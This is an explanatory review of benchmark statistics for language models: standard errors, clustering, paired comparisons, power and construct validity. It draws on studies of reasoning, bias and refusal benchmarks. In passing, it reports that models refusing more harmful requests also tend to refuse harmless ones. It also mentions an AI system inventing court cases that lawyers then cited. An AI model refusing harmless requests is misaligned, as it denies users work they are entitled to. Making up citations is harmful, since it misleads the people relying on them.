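Evaluators can misuse repeated answers in two ways. Some treat 500 items with four answers each as 2,000 independent results. This makes the interval too narrow, because a model that fails a hard item once will probably fail it again. Others run the whole benchmark several times and report the spread of the totals, which leaves out data noise. Wang finds this mistake in the published intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents. The spread is also a poor measure of prediction noise. In Wang's example of 100 items with five answers each, averaging the variance within items gives an estimate whose variance is about 500 times smaller.

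### Why a lower temperature does not help

Lowering the temperature, if the model still accepts that setting, can remove prediction noise because this noise comes from random sampling, but Miller advises against it. Suppose the items in the example above are true-or-false questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so every item with a chance of success above 0.5 becomes a certain success and every other item a certain failure. The prediction noise disappears, but the data noise triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps.

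Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the items. At temperature 1, it scores 67 percent on average. At temperature 0, it scores 75 percent, because it always gets the three quarters of items with a chance above 0.5 right and the rest wrong.

Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about program code, fit the first example. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. For multiple-choice items that a model answers in its first token, Miller suggests instead scoring each item by the probability the model gives the correct option. This removes prediction noise without changing the model's behaviour, but it does not work for models that reason before they answer.

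### Related items carry less information

The formulas so far apply to independent items, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. If a model misreads a passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong. Miller adjusts the standard error for such groups, or clusters:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

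Here s_ic is the score on item i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum covers every pair of different items in the same cluster. A pair adds to the error when both scores are above average or both are below it. If the items in each cluster always succeed or fail together, each cluster counts as a single item. If the items' scores are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero.

Miller computed both errors, in points, for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

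| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 questions | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error, which makes the variance nine times as large. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of independent questions, so DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

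Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many small tests from GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points for tests of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points for tests of ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95 percent confidence interval was about equally wide for both kinds of test, so it contained the true score only 51 percent of the time for the ten-template tests.

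A formula from survey research predicts that clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. With m = 10 and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the variance should be 7.7 times as large and the standard error 2.8 times as large. The standard error was actually about 3.5 times as large, more than predicted, because the 100-template tests used up much of the available pool and were unusually precise.

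Cluster corrections are unreliable when there are few clusters. When Qiu resampled whole templates from the ten-template tests, the intervals contained the true score 85 percent of the time. Qiu also drew 40 tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. When all 40 came from one repository, resampling repositories never produced an interval that contained the true score, because one repository provides no information about how repositories differ. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, the intervals contained the true score between 93 and 98 percent of the time in the mathematics tests and about 95 percent of the time on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench correction was small because the typical correlation within a repository was about 0.03.

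### Comparing two models on 164 items

HumanEval has 164 Python programming problems. Suppose models A and B each answer every problem once, with these invented results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 61 | 25 |
| A wrong | 16 | 62 |

Model A solves 86 problems (52.4 percent) and model B solves 77 (47.0 percent), a gap of 5.5 points. By convention, a gap is significant if its 95 percent interval excludes zero. If two models were equally good, a significant gap would still arise by chance in about 5 percent of comparisons.

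An unpaired comparison uses only the two totals. Each has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the standard error of their difference is √(3.9² + 3.9²) = 5.5 points. The interval for the difference is 5.5 ± 10.8, so A could be anywhere from 5 points worse to 16 points better.

A paired comparison uses the fact that both models answered the same problems. The evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each item and computes the standard error of those differences:

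SE_paired = √(Var(s_A − s_B) / n), where Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

When the models tend to succeed on the same items, the covariance is positive, which reduces the standard error. Here the difference is 0 on 123 problems, +1 on 25 and −1 on 16. Its variance is 0.25, half the sum of the two separate variances. The standard error falls to 3.9 points and the interval narrows to 5.5 ± 7.6, which still includes zero. This calculation needs no new data because the evaluator already has the answers.

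The last step is to reduce the prediction noise. Suppose 0.21 of the 0.25 is prediction noise and 0.04 is data noise, because nearly the same problems are hard for both models. Averaging ten answers per problem from each model divides the prediction noise by ten, so the variance becomes 0.04 + 0.021 = 0.061 and the standard error 1.9 points. If the average gap is now 5 points, the interval is 5 ± 3.8, and A is significantly better.

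These numbers agree with Wang's general table for HumanEval, which covers models that solve about half the problems:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

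Pairing or averaging alone reduces the error moderately, but using both reduces it by a factor of three to six. Pairing cancels most of the data noise, and averaging removes most of what remains.

Separating data noise from prediction noise in real results requires at least two answers per item and a correction for the prediction noise that remains after averaging. An average of K answers still contains 1/K of the prediction noise, so the variance of the item averages overstates the data noise. Wang measured this bias on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark with five answers each. Without the correction, estimates of the paired data variance were off by about 70 percent, even when Wang resampled the problems to simulate 2,000 items.

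Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how a count of wins can mislead. Dreadnought wins two of three tests, leading by 3.1 points on HumanEval (86.7 to 83.6 percent) and 2.7 on MGSM, while Galleon leads by 2.5 on MATH. But the paired standard errors are 2.1 points on HumanEval, 1.7 on MGSM (with clustering) and 0.7 on MATH, so only Galleon's lead is statistically significant.

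### How many items a 2-point gap requires

A significance threshold is not the same as the gap a test can reliably detect. If the threshold is 3.8 points and the true gap is also 3.8, chance will push the observed gap below the threshold half the time. Power is the probability that a test will find a gap of a given size to be significant, and evaluators commonly aim for 80 percent. Miller's formula gives the number of items needed:

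n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A² / K_A + σ_B² / K_B) / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent, and the 0.84 to a power of 80 percent. Here ω² is the data noise in the paired differences, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction noise, K_A and K_B are their numbers of answers per item, and δ is the true gap.

With the variances from the HumanEval example and a 2-point gap (δ = 0.02), the evaluator needs about 4,900 items with one answer each, or about 9,800 if the comparison is unpaired. Ten answers per item reduce the paired number to about 1,200, and more answers cannot reduce it below about 785. HumanEval's 164 problems are too few under any of these plans. Even with ten answers per problem, the evaluator can reliably detect only gaps of about 5.4 points or more. Halving δ quadruples the number of items, so a 1-point gap would need about 4,800 items with ten answers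 each.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. The example mistakenly uses a paired variance of 1/9. Its stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 730.

Standard software can also mislead evaluators. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.30 between their scores. A paired test needs 1,028 items. For an unpaired test, two widely used calculators and a standard textbook formula give 736 items per model. Users who multiply this figure by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing get 515, half the correct number, because 736 is the count for each of two separate groups.

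### What the noise looks like across real models

Wang measured the noise between all pairs of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in total. For models with similar scores, the paired error was usually predictable from one model's accuracy:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error gives a quick check on published scores. If two models score 82 and 80 percent on the same 500 items, the 2-point gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so one run does not show which model is better.

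Wang explains the pattern with a simple model of item difficulty. On each item, two similar models have the same chance of success, u. The distribution of u across items is U-shaped, so most items are either very easy or very hard for both models. Given u, the models' answers vary independently, and the variance of their difference is 2u(1 − u). For the U-shaped curve that Wang uses, this averages p(1 − p) over the items. The same calculation applies to two runs of a single model, so it is not unusual for a rerun on 500 items to score 80 percent instead of 82.

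Wang also found that paired prediction noise is usually larger than paired data noise. On the 500 MATH problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth in a SWE-bench Verified comparison of two training methods applied to the same starting model. With one answer per task, the gap between the two trained versions was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging results from five successive stages of training raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

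The rule of thumb underestimates the noise when models do little better than guessing on multiple-choice tests, because their correct answers are then largely unrelated. It also gives too small an error for a benchmark like DROP, because Wang's analysis leaves out clustering. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers.

Users may not care about average accuracy. Suppose model A has a 60 percent chance of answering each item correctly and model B has a 90 percent chance. A user who takes the most common answer from many attempts will get nearly everything right with either model. With enough answers, even a trivial gap between models becomes statistically significant, so the evaluator still has to decide what size of gap matters.

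### Mixed models

Pairing compares two language models at a time. Keller and colleagues analyse many together with generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields. In its simplest form, a mixed model sets the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), equal to the language model's ability minus the item's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from one distribution, usually normal. Results from every language model help estimate each item's difficulty, which makes the estimate of each language model's ability more precise. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses similar equations.

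Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 commercial models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. Using repeated answers without a mixed model also narrowed the intervals, but by less.

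The method also estimates where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their results differed more from question to question. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding questions on the table task and from repeating them on the logic task. On GPQA-Diamond, the method's difficulty estimates had little connection with the labels the question writers had assigned.

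The extra precision depends on assumptions, such as that the items' difficulties follow a single bell curve. If a benchmark combines many trivial items with a few nearly impossible ones, that curve fits badly and the interval may be too narrow. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data. A reader who doubts them can use the simple average with repeated answers, which needs fewer assumptions and gives a wider interval. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, offers a related Bayesian tool called HiBayES. Its estimates of the difference between two models are similar to those from conventional tests, but it also shows how uncertain the size of that difference is.

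### Small benchmarks

The normal approximation fails when a benchmark has few items. If a model answers all 20 items correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error. The interval then contains only 100 percent, even though 20 correct answers do not prove that the model can never fail. With 19 correct answers, the interval extends above 100 percent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results where the true accuracy was known. With 100 items, 95 percent intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time, and less often with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the items, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian method performed well.

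The Bayesian method first treats every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updates on the results. After c correct and w wrong answers, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + c, 1 + w) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95 percent of that distribution. For 20 correct answers out of 20, this interval runs from 84 to 99.9 percent, and the Wilson interval from 84 to 100 percent. Either interval takes a line or two of code to compute.

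Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Bayesian approach for clustered and paired data, where they found no conventional method that was both as good and easy to use. Their main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method starts from, which favours that method. When they changed the distribution, it generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. The choice of method matters little with a few hundred independent items, but a great deal with 30 competition problems.

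### The best of many scores

An interval calculated for one model or one planned comparison is too optimistic when applied to the top scorer among many models. If ten equally good models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the highest score will be 2.6 points too high on average. Models tested on the same items have correlated errors, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

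In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this "winner's curse" for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranked the entries again, and recorded how far the new leader's score on the draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They did this 5,000 times and scaled the average excess down to match the full benchmark. By this estimate, the top score of 79.2 percent, which two entries shared, was 0.9 points too high. At the top of the ranking, thirteen entries had overlapping ranges of plausible ranks. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

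To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked entries on half of a benchmark's items and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

Testing every pair of models creates a similar problem. Nine models form 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, a 5 percent threshold would produce about two false differences on average. Standard corrections require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied one such correction to a 2024 MMLU ranking and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, even though MMLU has 14,042 questions. Chandrahas had only total scores, and a paired analysis might have separated more of the models. In Kotawala's item-level results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version with 12,032 questions,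 four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten were too close for a test of that size to separate with 80 percent power. Allowing for clustering by subject raised this to six. Many neighbouring models on leaderboards that use judge models are also too close to separate. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) attributes this mainly to the limited sample of prompts and not to the judge.

Small benchmarks can still rank models if the gaps are large enough. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine recent models on about 160 tasks and found that the gaps between 34 of the 36 pairs of models remained significant after correction. For the other two pairs, the intervals extended about 4 points either side of the gap, roughly as wide as in the HumanEval example with ten answers per problem.

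### Errors that more items cannot reduce

A standard error reflects only the factors that varied in the evaluation. If every item uses the same prompt template, adding items does not reduce the error from the choice of template. Suppose the choice of items contributes an error of 1.7 points and the choice of template 1.5, for a total of √(1.7² + 1.5²) = 2.3 points. With a hundred times as many items, the error from items falls to 0.17, but the total is still 1.5. An interval based on items alone would then be about nine times too narrow.

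*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated measurement error by varying prompts, temperatures and judge models. On MMLU, the ordinary standard error was 57 percent smaller than one that allowed for the choice of prompt and of model under test. The gap should be smaller when evaluating one particular model, because differences between models are then irrelevant. Averaging over several prompts reduces the uncertainty that comes from prompt wording.

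Generalized accuracy also requires a population of items, and most benchmarks have no clear one. The formulas treat items as random draws, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17 percent of benchmark papers used any random sampling, and 7 percent used it exclusively. Benchmark creators more often write items themselves, reuse old tests or select items by a rule. The interval then describes, at best, other items that the same people might have produced in the same way. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators, where the problems are written with numbers that are easy to work with. Adding thousands of these problems would make the interval very narrow, but it would still not describe a model's accuracy on problems with awkward numbers.

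## Does a score measure what the test's name says?

Suppose a model scores 82 percent, with a standard error of 0.1 points, on a benchmark that its creators call a reasoning test. The small standard error is no evidence that the items test reasoning. Models might answer them from memory, or lose points for badly formatted answers. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what justifies a test's name, and researchers now apply their methods to language models.

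### Four kinds of evidence

Four of the seven kinds of evidence that Wallach and colleagues list are especially useful for checking benchmarks: content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity.

Content validity depends on whether a test's items cover the construct in sensible proportions. MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, as Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. A simple average gives law almost six times as much weight as chemistry. The idea of general intelligence doesn't justify that weighting, and a developer could raise a model's score just by training it further on legal questions.

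Convergent validity requires tests of the same construct to agree. GSM8K and MathQA both consist of mathematics word problems, so they should rank models similarly. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that they did not do so for models tested as released. Tests can also agree without measuring the construct they are named for. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose creators cite its agreement with other intelligence benchmarks as evidence that it measures general intelligence. If those benchmarks actually reflect how much computing power went into training, IntelliBench probably does too.

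Discriminant validity requires a test's scores to be less closely related to scores for other constructs than to scores for the same construct. For example, some reasoning benchmarks accept answers only in a strict data format. If such a benchmark ranks models much as a formatting test would, and differently from other reasoning tests, it probably shouldn't be called a reasoning benchmark.

Predictive validity is the extent to which a test score predicts results outside the test. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all since superseded, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home. On their own,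 the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. Participants using the models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases, a lower rate than the control group's.

The researchers then tested the models on 236 related questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on MedQA but its users succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. One reason may be that users left out important information, as they did in the first message of 16 of 30 sampled conversations. MedQA may still be a valid test of medical knowledge, but that is a different construct from helping a patient. The study included only three models, so it cannot show how well MedQA would predict the ranking of a larger group. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a similar result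 from 2025, in which high scores on medical exams did not predict performance on real clinical records.

### What 445 papers offered as evidence

The review by Bean and colleagues that found so little use of statistics was mainly about construct validity. It began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out those that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

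One expert answered a set of questions about each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. For 46 papers, a second expert did the same. Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic that allows for chance:

κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here p is the share of matching answers and k is the number of possible answers. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average κ was 0.524, which on a yes-or-no question means matching answers for 76 percent of papers. The review's percentages are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest.

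Most papers (78.2 percent) defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested. Harmlessness, for example, has many possible meanings. About 59 percent of the benchmarks therefore had no widely agreed definition, counting those whose papers gave none. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a request into a working database query. Constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe, were more common.

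Of the papers, 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity. The reviewers were lenient and accepted as evidence a creator's argument that a design better captured what users want. Only 35.2 percent compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, which is necessary for convergent evidence.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites these figures and concludes that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, because a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has shown that it is. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K in detail and judged it generally valid for school mathematics, even though its creators did not analyse the models' errors and contamination has probably raised scores. They were more doubtful about it as evidence of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and the benchmark does not separate the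 two. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Testing the names against the scores

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to find out whether scores behave as the benchmarks' names imply, which a review of papers cannot show. They labelled each benchmark by what its creators said it measured. Seventeen had one of four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarization), and 39 had one of seven safety labels (bias, ethics, privacy, refusal, over-refusal, safety detection or unsafe behaviour). Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones.

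The team excluded four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and another four because formatting problems had distorted the ranking. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions were to reply with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 items was a route with two steps, such as "west north". On those items, 47 of the models scored zero.

For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues compared the order in which each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

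ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If two benchmarks rank five models identically except for swapping the top two, Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Two benchmarks with the same label should have a higher correlation than two with different labels.

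A second analysis used the individual answers on the 37 benchmarks whose items are scored as right or wrong. It predicted each answer from the item's difficulty and a latent trait of the model, much like the mixed models described earlier. For each pair of benchmarks, one version gave each model a single trait for both, and another gave it a separate trait for each. The researchers hid 20 percent of the answers and scored each version's predictions of them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate traits hardly improve the AUC, one trait describes both benchmarks about as well as two do.

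| Benchmarks compared | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two benchmarks with the same safety label | 0.032 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave conflicting results. The average correlation between them was 0.29 lower than between capability benchmarks that shared a label. For refusal, bias and safety detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative. A model could therefore look good on one bias benchmark and poor on another, and its developer could choose which result to publish.

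Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Apart from those for summarization, they correlated as strongly with benchmarks that had a different capability label as with those that had the same one. In the table, the gain for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark lies between the gain for two knowledge benchmarks and the gain for two reasoning benchmarks, so the two names did not correspond to different rankings of these models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlated more with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, but by only 0.04 on average.

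Refusal and over-refusal were an exception. Their average correlation was −0.42, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues count this as a success, since over-refusal benchmarks were designed to capture something that refusal benchmarks missed. But a single tendency to refuse could produce the same pattern by raising one score and lowering the other. The large gain in the table does not rule this out, because the single-trait version cannot represent an inverse relationship.

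### When the method matters more than the concept

Test scores can agree because the tests share a method. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a check for this in 1959, and Desai and colleagues adapted it to benchmarks. Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias were one coherent quality, the gender scores from different benchmarks should agree. Instead, a benchmark's gender score agreed much more closely with its own race score than with another benchmark's gender score. The average correlations differed by 0.72.

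The researchers also used a regression to predict how strongly pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks correlate, based on whether they share a scoring format or a concept. With three scoring formats (multiple choice, exact matching of free text, and free text scored by a judge model), the coefficients were 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When the researchers distinguished only between judge models and all other scoring, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

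Format can matter this much because a score reflects everything a task requires. A multiple-choice test requires a model to compare options and return a letter, whatever the subject, while a free-text refusal test presents a harmful request and records what the model does. A multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, a refusal benchmark, ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the free-text refusal tests. Picking the safe option from a list may be a different ability from turning down a request.

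However, the regression does not separate format from concept well. The appendix shows that judge models scored all the refusal benchmarks except the multiple-choice one, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. Two benchmarks in the same format were therefore nearly always both refusal tests or both capability tests. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks correlate strongly with each other anyway, so format could predict similarity better than concept even if format itself had no effect. The comparison of gender and race scores avoids this problem and is better evidence. The results also hardly changed when a different judge model rescored four of the benchmarks, so the choice of judge does not explain them.

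### Why a bias benchmark tracks reasoning

BBQ is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not provide enough information. A model that associates strength with men may answer "John", but a model that is bad at noticing missing information may also give that answer.

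Accuracy cannot distinguish between these causes. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 such items correctly. The first model's 20 errors all follow the stereotype, while 10 of the second's follow it and 10 go against it. Only the first shows a consistent bias, but their accuracy is the same. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often.

Other researchers had already linked BBQ accuracy to reasoning. To test this link, Desai and colleagues calculated BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning than to the other bias benchmarks.

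DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was more closely related to knowledge. The model predicts from details such as age, race and education whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and differences between groups lower its score. A model that knows more about real inequality may produce larger differences and score worse. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, remained much closer to other over-refusal benchmarks than to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, which shows that the method does not reassign every benchmark to a capability.

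These results matter because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. A rise in BBQ accuracy from one model to the next could be due entirely to better reasoning.

### What a weak correlation can mean

Two tests of the same construct can disagree even if both are good. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up ratings of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, which need not correlate. Bias may also have components that need not correlate. A model could treat job applicants equally but write stories full of stereotypes, and valid tests of the two behaviours would then rank models differently. Desai and colleagues therefore do not treat weak correlations among safety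 benchmarks as proof of poor construction. Weak correlations are still a reason to report the two behaviours separately.

The labels are also a source of doubt. Many creators describe their constructs vaguely, so Desai and colleagues had to group the benchmarks broadly, and some with the same label may not have been meant to measure the same thing. Random error also weakens correlations, and the study's sample of the MATH benchmark had only 30 items.

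High correlations between different capabilities are also hard to interpret. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion weights, and larger models tend to do better on most tasks, which raises the correlations between all capability benchmarks. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for overall strength, so knowledge and reasoning scores might be less correlated among models of similar strength.

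The findings do not depend on old models. Eight of the nine main results held both among models released before October 2024 and among those released later. The ninth, the check with OR-Bench, had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant with half as many models. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38) than among the older ones (0.21).

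### Three accounts of validity

Researchers who study correlations between benchmarks assume that correlations can show what a test measures, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether they can. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts.

On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defended in 2004, a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the liquid expand. Freiesleben objects that nobody has shown that reasoning exists inside a language model as a distinct attribute. Defenders can point to research that traces a model's behaviour to particular internal components, though so far it has mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. They can also accept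 that nobody should claim to measure a model's reasoning until someone finds it. Freiesleben considers that too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people predict what a model will do whether or not they name a real part of it.

On the inferential account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. The same test could be valid for choosing a homework assistant and invalid for approving a medical device. Freiesleben objects that this account gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. One reply, found in Kane's own work, is that for abstract constructs evaluators can combine the inferential account with a theory of how constructs are related.

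Such a theory is central to the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 and Freiesleben prefers. A nomological network is a set of expected relationships between constructs and observable results, and a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. For reasoning, Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top.

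An evaluator would first write down the network, then build and validate a benchmark for each narrow task. For example, an item in one task could ask the model to continue the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores. The evaluator would then check whether this score correlates with working memory, as the theory predicts, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

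Under this theory, the general factor should affect both reasoning and knowledge, so the high correlations that Desai and colleagues found between them are unsurprising. The problem is that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks as well as benchmarks with the same label agreed with each other. Either the benchmarks are poor or the human theory does not fit language models, and we cannot tell which from correlations alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature.

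Borsboom argues against the nomological account that no correlation, however large, shows that a test measures something real. Freiesleben replies that a real cause would produce systematic correlations, so a test that lacks them fails on either account. This reply shows that correlations are necessary, but not that they are sufficient.

### Do human tests work on models?

Sühr and colleagues doubt that a theory of human abilities is the right place to start. Psychologists validate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and its scores may mean something else for anyone outside that population. The formal requirement is measurement invariance:

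F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the level of the trait, g for the group and F for the distribution of answers. A person and a model with the same level of the trait should have the same chance of giving each answer. If they do not, equal scores are not evidence of equal ability.

A language model can get a typical human score on a personality test that hasn't measured its personality. On a common questionnaire, people's average scores range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, depending on the trait. The questionnaire balances statements such as "I am outgoing" with opposites such as "I am quiet", and reverses the scoring for the opposites. A model that strongly agrees with both gets 5 and 1, an average of 3, so it appears to have a typical human personality although it has agreed with everything. Sühr and colleagues report that some models seem to answer this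 way.

A similar problem can affect professional exams. People who pass a bar exam rarely invent court cases, so clients can reasonably infer more from a pass than the exam tests directly. That inference may fail for a model that passes. Sühr and colleagues mention that a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases an AI system had made up.

Freiesleben's best reply is that the technical meaning of a word like "reasons" should start close to the human one, because people who hear that a model "reasons" will expect what they would expect from a person. Researchers can then revise the network where models turn out to differ. Sühr and colleagues partly agree, saying that claims about "machine intelligence" must fit the networks established for humans. They would also like researchers to define new traits that describe how models differ from one another. Neither side objects to using an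 exam to measure how many of its questions a model can answer.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks but still defends them. He called them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026). He explains why in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article introducing his book of the same name. Researchers published their test sets and competed on them for years. This went against statistical theory, but the competition produced better models.

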